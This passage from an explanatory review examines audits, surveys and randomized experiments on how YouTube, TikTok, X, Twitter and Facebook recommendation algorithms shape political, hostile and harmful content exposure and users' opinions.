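The gap was positive for all three rules. It was small for centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right material in the history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so 20 extra videos widened it by about 0.04 to 0.06. The same held after three or four far-right videos in a row, when a system that overreacts to recent viewing should have recommended more of them.

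A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when a user's viewing does. Bots watched 30 far-right videos, then watched videos from a centrist person's history. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after 30 to 40 of the new videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos instead of 30 delayed the change on the homepage further but did not affect how fast the sidebar changed. Someone who has lost interest in far-right videos may still see them each time they open the site.

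These results are strong evidence against the idea that passively following YouTube's recommendations leads people to the far right. They apply to the period after 2019 and to desktop computers. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

The subtraction is also hard to interpret because the control bot repeats what a person watched while YouTube's recommender was running. The experiment therefore compares a person who chooses among recommendations, searches and outside links with a bot that accepts whatever YouTube recommends. It cannot show what the person would have watched if YouTube had made no recommendations. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the tastes that the method attributes to the person.

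### YouTube Shorts

Viewers choose less of what they see in short-video feeds, because each swipe brings up the next video. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes an audit that began with clips about the South China Sea and Taiwan's election. Relevance to the subject dropped immediately after the first recommendation, and the feed shifted to entertainment. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) tracks the same kind of drift by comparing still images from the videos, which is quicker than analysing whole videos.

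Drift towards entertainment is the reverse of a rabbit hole, though it could still matter if it makes news hard to find. The result also depends on the method, because an account that watches every clip for equally long gives the feed no signal of a preference for politics, and so poorly represents a viewer who lingers on one subject.

### Partisan skew on TikTok

TikTok's For You feed also plays one video after another. Ibrahim and colleagues created 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks before the American election of November 2024, and placed them in New York, Texas and Georgia. On its first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels. It then spent six days watching whatever the feed recommended. Neutral accounts, which ran only in Georgia, skipped the first day. TikTok blocked some accounts and others failed, which left 323 usable runs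 out of 567, with about 284,000 recommendations.

Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts by majority vote. Only about a quarter of the recommendations had transcripts, but the researchers checked a sample of the rest and found a similar partisan mix.

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. Most of that difference came from attacks. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

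An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), tested whether the popularity of Republican videos could explain the skew. The researchers simulated a lottery in which a video's chance of being drawn depended on a measure of engagement, such as likes. If Republican videos had 45% of the likes and Democratic ones 55%, for example, the lottery would produce a skew of 0.45 − 0.55, or −0.10. They tried 48 versions with different measures and penalties for older videos. Most produced a Democratic skew, and none came near the observed Republican skew of about 0.20.

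That rules out the public measures of popularity as an explanation, but TikTok also uses unpublished ones, such as how long people watch. The researchers matched the training channels by followers and likes, but eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to office-holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators. TikTok may have treated the accounts trained on Democratic videos as fans of politicians and those trained on Republican videos as fans of influencers. The researchers say they cannot tell whether TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the skew.

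Feeds on both sides became more partisan as the election approached. Every account was new and lasted only a week, so either TikTok or the available videos must have changed, rather than accounts being shown more partisan videos the longer they were used. Within a single week, however, political videos surged after the first day of training and then declined, although they stayed well above the level on neutral accounts.

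The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report seeing more material from their own side. The sample was not representative, and people remember a year's feed imprecisely, but the answers are consistent with the audit's findings. The audit ended on 11 November, when TikTok improved its detection of bots.

### Accounts posing as teenagers

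Ibrahim and colleagues set the ages of all their accounts between 22 and 24, and caution that adolescents may get different feeds. The concern about teenagers is also different, namely that their feeds will fill up with depressive and suicidal videos, as in Amnesty International's research on TikTok.

Chance greatly affects the most obvious measure for such audits, which is how many minutes pass before an account posing as a teenager receives something about self-harm or eating disorders. Suppose 1% of all videos on an app concern these subjects, an account watches four videos a minute, and the feed is random. The first such video will take 25 minutes to appear on average. But an account has an 11% chance of seeing one within three minutes, and if researchers run ten accounts, the chance that at least one account does is about 70%. A headline about the fastest account would then describe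 a chance result from a feed that had not responded to the teenager at all.

Comparing accounts is more informative than examining one. If an auditor lingers on videos about weight with one account but not with another of the same age, the difference in what the two accounts receive over several hours measures how strongly the feed responds. A third account with an adult's age would show whether the platform protects minors. With only one account of each kind, the differences could be due to chance.

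An audit's findings also depend on how researchers classify the videos. A broad category such as "mental health" includes both videos about recovering from an eating disorder and videos that teach people how to hide one. Both could upset a vulnerable viewer, but only the second kind clearly should never be recommended to a child, so an audit that reports the two separately is harder for a company to dismiss.

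Platforms can fairly object that a scripted account that pauses on every video about weight doesn't behave like a typical teenager. This objection is weaker here than in audits of political content, because the children most at risk may behave in roughly that way, and a feed that is safe for the average user can still harm them.

### Political and low-credibility posts on X

Morosini and colleagues compared X's For You feed with its chronological Following feed and found a higher share of toxic posts in For You. Fewer audits examine how accounts gain their followers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites one in which test accounts built their networks with or without the platform's "Who to Follow" suggestions. This design can detect the influence of past suggestions, which comparing the two feeds does not reveal.

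*Rabble-Rousers* studies which accounts were visible to users of Twitter before it became X, and presents its results as a description, not an estimate of what the algorithm caused. The same caution applies to the low impression counts of low-credibility posts in Li and Gao's data. These counts compare two kinds of post within one system, so they don't show whether low-credibility posts would have received more or fewer impressions in a chronological feed. Experiments that assign people to one feed or the other are better suited to answering that question.

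### X and the 2024 riots in the United Kingdom

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in northern England. Posts on X soon falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum-seeker who had arrived by boat. Riots followed in several towns, and crowds attacked mosques and accommodation for asylum-seekers. Amnesty International's *UK* (2025), a technical explainer, concludes that X's recommender system contributed to these harms.

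Amnesty International did its analysis by reading the code and weights that Twitter released in March 2023 and combining this with public view counts, rather than by auditing feeds. X did not respond to the questions Amnesty sent in July 2025.

Posts speculating that the killer was a Muslim, a refugee or a foreigner had an estimated 27 million impressions within a day. A post calling for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum-seekers had 310,000 views, although its author had fewer than 9,000 followers. Amnesty International also examined 292 posts and reposts that the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, known as Tommy Robinson, made over six days in August. About 15% had more than a million views each, although he had about 900,000 followers.

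Robinson's posts had over 580 million views in the two weeks after the attack, but that total doesn't by itself show that they reached people beyond his followers. At his rate of 292 posts in six days, he would have published about 680 in two weeks. If each follower had seen each post once, the total would have been about 610 million views. Few followers see every post, so his posts probably did reach many other people. The posts with more views than he had followers are better evidence of that.

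Even those views could have come from reposts, searches, news sites or X's list of trending topics, where the false name given to the killer appeared. Amnesty International acknowledges that resharing and the public's interest in a crisis may explain part of the reach. It had no baseline, such as the number of views the same posts would have received in a chronological feed.

The code provides a plausible mechanism, since the 2023 weights heavily rewarded predicted replies and boosted paying accounts, which several of the most influential posters had. But the released version was 16 months old by the time of the riots, and it lacked the trained models and many settings. The penalty for reports uses the predicted chance of a report, so it can lower a post's score before anyone has complained, although Amnesty International argues that it protects people only once users have reported a post,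 typically after it has spread. It is unknown whether the model predicted many reports for these posts.

The last step, from reading the posts to joining a riot, rests on other evidence. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the disorder. That finding does not address how X ranked the posts. To separate the effect of the ranking from that of the posts themselves, an investigator would need X's records of whether each view came from the For You feed, the Following feed, a search or a repost. Amnesty International has asked Ofcom to demand such information from X.

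### The same feed against different baselines

Audits of different platforms have found that feeds respond quickly to what an account watches. Watching political videos for fifty minutes was enough to tilt YouTube's homepage, and one day was enough on TikTok. The response fades when the account stops showing a preference, as in YouTube's sidebar and within each week of the TikTok audit. A person who keeps watching would not see it fade, so these findings are compatible with the reports of teenagers whose feeds fill up with one subject.

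Whether a recommender makes people's viewing more extreme depends on what its recommendations are compared with. Across Haroon and colleagues' test accounts, an increase of 1 in the slant of the training videos was associated with an increase of 0.36 in the slant of the first eight homepage recommendations. An account trained on videos with a slant of 0.8 would therefore get YouTube recommendations about 0.29 further right than those of an account trained on neutral videos, but closer to the centre than the videos it was trained on.

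| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Partisan and centrist test accounts on YouTube | Partisan accounts get more partisan recommendations |
| Bots that follow recommendations and the people whose histories they copied | The bots' viewing is less partisan |
| TikTok's recommendations and a lottery weighted by engagement | The recommendations are more Republican |
| X's For You and Following feeds | For You has a higher share of toxic posts |

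Audits of the same platform can find partisan skews in opposite directions. Ibrahim's team ran 360 bots on YouTube and found a skew to the left, which they reported in *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. In Haroon and colleagues' audit of YouTube, 44% of centrist accounts had a right-leaning video at the top of their homepage, and about 26% had a left-leaning one. The two teams used different methods to train their accounts and to classify videos as left or right, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

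## Surveys matched to feeds: whether people want what they are shown

An audit can show how many posts in a feed are hostile, but not whether the person reading it wanted them. To find out, researchers collect the posts an algorithm chose for someone and a second set for comparison, then survey that person. They can ask about each post, or ask what the person values in life and then check which values the posts express.

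The comparison set matters because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry commentators will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. If the ranked feed is angrier than a chronological feed from those accounts, the choice of accounts doesn't fully explain the anger. But the person may like the angriest posts best and have no way to ask for only those. Researchers can test that possibility by asking people about individual posts.

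### Twitter users rate their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, ran this test with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that covered the page while copying the first ten tweets of their ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers downloaded the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each participant then rated all of these tweets, about 20, in random order. They judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like this one. For political tweets, they also rated partisanship and hostility, and said how the tweet made them feel about each political side.

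The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Rating | Difference in the ranked timeline |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
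| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility between political sides | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so the timeline that kept them there longer also showed them political tweets they said they liked less. The difference for political tweets, 0.18, is small and does not mean that people generally rejected the ones they got.

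Readers felt happier with the ranked timeline, by 0.12, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and calmer, because Twitter tests whether its rankings bring people back.

Like the figures for toxic posts on X, these describe the whole effect of switching feeds. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. They had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally scroll past. They reported their feelings about the other side straight after each tweet, and those feelings may not have lasted.

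### A timeline built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new timeline, with ties broken at random.

This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. People had asked for less hostility towards their own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

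Milli and colleagues greatly reduced hostile content, without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, by changing how they broke ties. Suppose someone wants six of 20 tweets, is indifferent to eight and rejects six. In a feed of ten, the six wanted tweets go in, and four of the eight fill the remaining places. The researchers gave those places to tweets without hostility instead of choosing at random. A hostile tweet that the reader wanted would still get in.

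The researchers note that they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the pool contained more of them. Still, a ranking that reduces hostility may not be the one people enjoy most. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings in a field experiment and found slightly less polarization but also slightly fewer reports of positive experiences.

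### Comparing feeds with people's values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked people about their values instead of about posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's For You and Following feeds, and a survey measured how much the person cared about each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition and humility.

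A language model scored the values each post expressed. The researchers had trained it on judgments from *Whose Values?* (2025), in which 1,079 people made 32,370 annotations of 5,211 posts. People see different values in the same post, so the model adjusts its scores to each reader.

The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in For You. Leaving out strangers' posts makes this a closer test of selection than the comparison of whole timelines on Twitter. Tradition, security and following rules, which Schwartz groups as "conservation", raised a post's chance of appearing the most, while caring for other people and for nature ("self-transcendence") lowered it the most.

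To compare this pattern with people's own values, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank)/(n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values ranked. The study used all 19, but Schwartz's four groups are enough to show the method. The second column below ranks the groups by the study's amplification estimates. The two people are invented.

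| Group of values | Rank by amplification | Rank for person A | Rank for person B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Openness to change | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-enhancement (such as power and achievement) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-transcendence | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Correlation with amplification | | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The squared differences for person A add up to 14, which gives 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The same pattern of amplification suits person B, who puts tradition and security first.

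Among the real participants, people's values correlated on average at 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the algorithm amplified. People had chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, and For You tended to favour the posts that fitted those values less well. The negative correlation is weak and appeared mainly among Democrats, at −0.23 in the original study and −0.20 in a replication. For Republicans it was close to zero, at −0.04 and then 0.04.

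Participants had not noticed the full extent of the mismatch. Epstein and colleagues asked them which values the algorithm seemed to promote, and in both parties the answers correlated slightly positively with their own values.

### Are replies to blame?

The mismatch probably comes from how people respond to posts they dislike. For 24 hours, the extension also recorded participants' likes, reposts and replies. The table shows how well the values in the posts they responded to matched their own.

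| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts they agreed with, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to argue, that X's model learns to predict those replies, and that the For You feed then shows them more posts to argue with.

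This fits what X's former head of product said about ragebait, but the evidence is thin. Replies made up 6.8% of the engagement, and the analysis covered 961 actions by 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. The researchers cite a reply weight 27 times that of a like, but that comes from the 2023 formula, and X has not published the weights it used in autumn 2024. Posts that were popular across the whole platform also matched Republicans' values better, so popularity could produce some of the partisan gap even if Democrats never replied to anything. Epstein and colleagues say no one has yet run a causal test of their explanation.

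Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a university news article about the study, reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The figures for likes and reposts show the opposite. Only Democrats' replies went slightly more often to content they disagreed with.

### Whether the answers are a better guide than behaviour

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people can say in a survey that they want serious journalism without intending to read it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested what happens when a recommender selects content based on such stated ideals.

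First, 898 people rated news articles twice, for how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. Models trained on those ratings then recommended one article to each new participant. Participants could accept it or choose a random one from a set of ten, but everyone read the recommended article regardless of their choice. The results below come from the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. All rows except the first show averages on a seven-point scale.

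| | Recommendation based on actual preferences | Recommendation based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People gave the last four answers after reading, so they were judging something they had done. That counts against the view that ideals are mere talk. But the benefits are still self-reported, and someone who likes to seem serious could flatter themselves in both surveys. The first row also shows a practical problem, since 60% of the people offered an "ideal" article preferred a random one.

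In the experiment, people's stated preferences about the same article also differed depending on whether they were asked about their actual or ideal wishes. The question about tweets fell somewhere between the two, and Schwartz's values are closer to ideal wishes.

A post that conflicts with someone's values can still be worth their time. This objection applies more strongly to Epstein and colleagues' study of values than to Milli and colleagues' study, in which Twitter users could say yes to a tweet they disagreed with. In Epstein and colleagues' study, a thoughtful defence of tradition counts as a poor match for a reader who cares little about tradition, even if they were glad to read it. Michael Bernstein, the senior author, told Stanford HAI that feeds should not give people only what they agree with. The team has built an extension that re-ranks feeds by users' own values. Its method,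 described by Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), lets people set the weight of each value themselves. Epstein warned that the extension could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes.

Language models can also misjudge posts. In the Twitter study, people reported what they wanted themselves, so a model's errors could not affect those answers. For emotion and hostility, Milli and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings by GPT-4, which could read only the text, and got similar results. *Whose Values?* depends much more heavily on its model. In its defence, the paper reports that people agreed with the model's personalised predictions more than they agreed with one another, but this is weak evidence of accuracy if people disagree a lot. Random errors would mostly weaken the correlations, but a model that overestimated tradition in Republican posts could distort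 the comparison between parties.

### How platforms train ranking on survey answers

Platforms that train ranking on survey answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings, get few answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire on about 0.5% of video views and that under 2% of those get a click. A million views therefore produce about 5,000 questionnaires and fewer than 100 responses, compared with a million records of viewing time.

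Kuaishou trains a small separate part of its model on the questionnaires, to keep the viewing data from outweighing the answers, and uses it to adjust the main ranking slightly. In a seven-day test in two parts of the service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. However, Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so the survey excludes people who swiped away at once.

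Meta gets more use from its survey answers by learning how they relate to predictions it already makes for every video, such as the chance of a like. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking people how well a video matched their interests. People agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's older rules and 63.2% of those identified by the survey-trained model, so more than a third of the new model's matches were still wrong. In a test on over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%.

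Engagement rose in both companies' tests, which makes such changes easy for a platform to accept. The political tweets on Twitter are a harder case, because ranking them by people's survey answers might have reduced the time people spent on Twitter.

The choice of survey question can settle that conflict in the platform's favour. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, compared three questions on a large platform's video feed in 18 countries to see which answers would help predict whether a person came back the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78.0% of the time.

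| Question about the video | Answers | Accuracy with the answers added |
|---|---|---|
| Would you return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Does it match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |
| Was it worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |

The researchers built the first question into the ranking. In a 14-day test, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.4%, while sessions per user rose by 0.03%. These are improvements for users, but judging a question by how well it predicts return visits favours answers that serve the platform's own goal. Someone who cannot stop watching dieting videos might truthfully say they are very likely to return for more. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown longer-term value to users.

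### Correcting for people who don't answer

In *USM*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) describe how TikTok corrects for differences between people who answer its surveys and people who ignore them. A model predicts each person's chance of answering, and TikTok divides the weight of their answer by that chance, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance counts ten times as much as one from someone with a 20% chance.

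Suppose TikTok asks 1,000 people whether a video is inappropriate. Half are keen to answer, with a 20% chance of responding, and 10% of that half think the video is inappropriate. The other half are reluctant to answer, with a 2% chance of responding, and 30% of that half think it is inappropriate.

| | People asked | Answers | Objections | Weight per answer | Weighted objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
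| Keen | 500 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Reluctant | 500 | 10 | 3 | 50 | 150 |

In the raw answers, 13 out of 110 people objected, or 12%. The weighted figure is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%, which is correct. But it depends heavily on ten reluctant people, and if one more of them had objected, it would have been 25%.

With the correction, TikTok's survey model reduced the share of answers in which users called a video inappropriate by 3.5% in one test. After TikTok launched the full system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Meta weights its answers in a similar way and still lists survey bias as an unsolved problem. The method assumes that the few reluctant people who answer resemble the many who don't. If those who don't answer object to different videos, weighting cannot recover their views. Yu and colleagues add that some people who do answer may be choosing at random.

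## Experiments that switch the ranking algorithm on or off

Surveys can show whether people value the posts in their feeds, but not whether seeing those posts for months changes what they think. To test that, researchers randomly assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed and compare the two groups. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the feed.

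Like the comparisons of X's two feeds, such an experiment measures the whole effect of switching, not the effect of one weight or rule. It also changes the feeds of scattered individuals while everyone else's stay the same. Suppose ranking a person's own feed raises their hostility to the other party by 2 points on some scale, and angrier posts from friends, whose feeds are also ranked, raise it by another 3. Switching off ranking for everybody would remove all 5 points, but the experiment can only detect the 2 that come from the person's own feed.

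### Twitter's holdout group

In the longest-running experiment of this kind, Twitter kept 1% of users on the chronological timeline from 2016. By 2020 this group included nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared the group with a random 4% of users who had the ranked timeline.

The team, which included Twitter staff, took 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries. From April to mid-August 2020, it counted how many people in each group saw at least one of a party's tweets. This measure of amplification counts people instead of impressions:

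amplification = (share of the ranked group reached ÷ share of the chronological group reached) − 1

A gain of 100% means the ranked timeline doubled a party's reach. All the major parties gained from ranking, but the main right-wing party gained significantly more than its left-wing rival in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the United Kingdom, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. The difference in Germany was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which counts against the idea that ranking favoured extremes.

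Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. Both results can be true because a party's politicians share some of their audience. In an invented example, each party has two politicians, and ranking doubles the reach of all four from 100 people to 200.

| | People who saw both politicians, chronological | Party's total reach, chronological | People who saw both politicians, ranked | Party's total reach, ranked | Party's amplification |
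|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 50 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 133% |
| Party B | 50 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 67% |

Party A's extra views went to new people, while many of party B's went to people who were already seeing its other politician. The finding is about each party's combined audience, so a headline saying that Twitter boosted right-wing politicians would overstate it.

The researchers also examined tweets that linked to American news outlets. Partisan outlets gained more than those rated centrist, and the partisan right gained slightly more than the partisan left. But some of these results depended on which of two organisations' ratings they used to classify the outlets.

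People in the chronological group still saw tweets that users with ranked timelines had shared, which probably made the two groups more alike and the estimates too small. Twitter had also used comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked timeline kept changing. The figures measure only exposure, under a system that X has since replaced. The chronological group would have been useful for studying opinions because its members had never had a ranked timeline, but Huszár and colleagues did not survey them.

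### Three experiments during the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers measured opinions in three experiments around the 2020 American presidential election. They recruited volunteers through invitations at the top of people's feeds, then changed the volunteers' feeds from late September to late December.

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues led the chronological-feed experiment, which had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). A second experiment removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third, which demoted posts from friends, Pages and groups whose politics, as estimated by a Facebook model, matched the participant's. The researchers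 made the demotion as strong as they could without nearly emptying some people's feeds. Their sample was 23,377 Facebook users.

The table gives the results for Facebook. Most of the figures for the first two experiments come from the academic team's summary, NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), and Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). A dash means these sources give no comparable figure.

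| | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | No reshares | Fewer like-minded posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% | 36.2% |
| Posts from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% | 27.9% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% | about 1.8% | – |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | about 1.8% | – | 2.8% |
| Daily time on Facebook, compared with the average monthly user | 73% more | 37% more | 64% more | no significant change |

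The participants were already unusually heavy users. Compared with the group that kept the usual ranking, the chronological group spent about 21% less time on Facebook (1.37 ÷ 1.73 = 0.79), and the group without reshares spent about 5% less. The chronological group moved some of that time to other companies' apps, which also recommend content. Iyer reports an extra 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the whole study.

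The chronological feed was more civil but contained more material from untrustworthy sources. One likely reason is that turning off the ranking algorithm also turns off the demotions built into it. Removing reshares took away good information as well as bad. It cut political news by more than half, and participants knew less about the news.

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarization. The chronological feed also had no detectable effect on political knowledge or polarization over issues. Nyhan and colleagues tested eight main outcomes, including extreme views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on any of them. They also checked 272 results for subgroups, such as people who had previously seen mostly like-minded posts, and found no significant effects.

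Their first explanation is that political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, so even a large change to the feed was a small change in all the political information a person came across. Their second is that participants partly offset the change, because they were more likely than the control group to respond to the like-minded posts they did see.

Nyhan and colleagues chose, for ethical reasons, to reduce like-minded posts rather than increase them. They warn that adding such posts could polarize people even if removing them has no effect. The participants had also been using Facebook for years, and a three-month experiment could not measure the effects of that earlier use.

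### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (September 2024) that the chronological-feed experiment had not tested Facebook's usual ranking. Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, which Tech Policy Press describes as ways to slow viral posts and moderate inflammatory ones more heavily. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes in their paper. A reader could therefore conclude that Facebook's everyday algorithm protects people from misinformation, even though the experiment had tested an emergency version.

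Bagchi and colleagues found, in a separate set of Facebook data, that the share of news-link views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

A rough calculation suggests that without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would still have had less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by 22% to 32% instead of 41%. If the chronological feed's share is set at 100, the ranked feed's share was about 59. If the changes had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the whole experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), or 22% below the chronological feed's. But the fall began on 3 November, so it could have affected only about 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Adjusting for that gives about 68, or 32% below.

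That calculation treats two different measures as one. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users and Pages with repeated misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets rated poorly for accuracy. The effect of the changes may also have been larger than 24%, because false claims about the election were probably spreading faster at the time. Meta has not published the timing or effects of most of the 63 changes, so outsiders can't determine how large the correction should be.

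The original researchers replied with a letter in *Science*, which had published their experiment. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. But Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed the changes widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to University College Dublin, but it had no right to approve the paper before publication.

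The objection also affects the results on attitudes. If Facebook's everyday ranking polarizes people more than the emergency version did, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a ranking that was too mild. In each of the other two experiments, both groups kept a ranked feed, so the emergency changes may have removed some of the posts whose effects the researchers wanted to measure.

### Turning the algorithm on at X

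The Meta experiment could only test the effect of turning ranking off, because all its participants had been using a ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both turning ranking on and turning it off. The researchers did this without X's help, by paying people to use one of the two tabs X already offered.

The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 active American users completed it. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds, which produced four groups.

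| At the end of the experiment | Chronological throughout | Switched to the algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
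| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The random comparisons are between the first two columns and between the last two. Turning the algorithm on moved the results in every row in a conservative direction, and turning it off made no significant difference to any of them. Turning it on shifted an index of all the questions about policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample past about 5% of the other participants.

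The main result comes from the 1,206 of 4,965 participants who began with the chronological feed. The group that began with the algorithm was three times as large, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect there. Most of the change in views was among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a detectable effect on the researchers' combined measure of affective polarization and party loyalty. The estimated effects were −0.004 and 0.002 standard deviations, respectively.

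Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in their algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithm shifted the mix towards conservative posts, but liberal posts were still more common in both feeds, at 33.0% and 32.0%. The types of accounts shown changed more. News organisations' share fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

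### Whether newly followed accounts explain the lasting effect

Nature Asia's *Xのアルゴリズムは政治的態度に影響を与えるかもしれない* (2026), a press release in Japanese and English, reports that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment did not test this directly, because no participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence from the people who began with the algorithm and kept their opinions after moving to the chronological feed.

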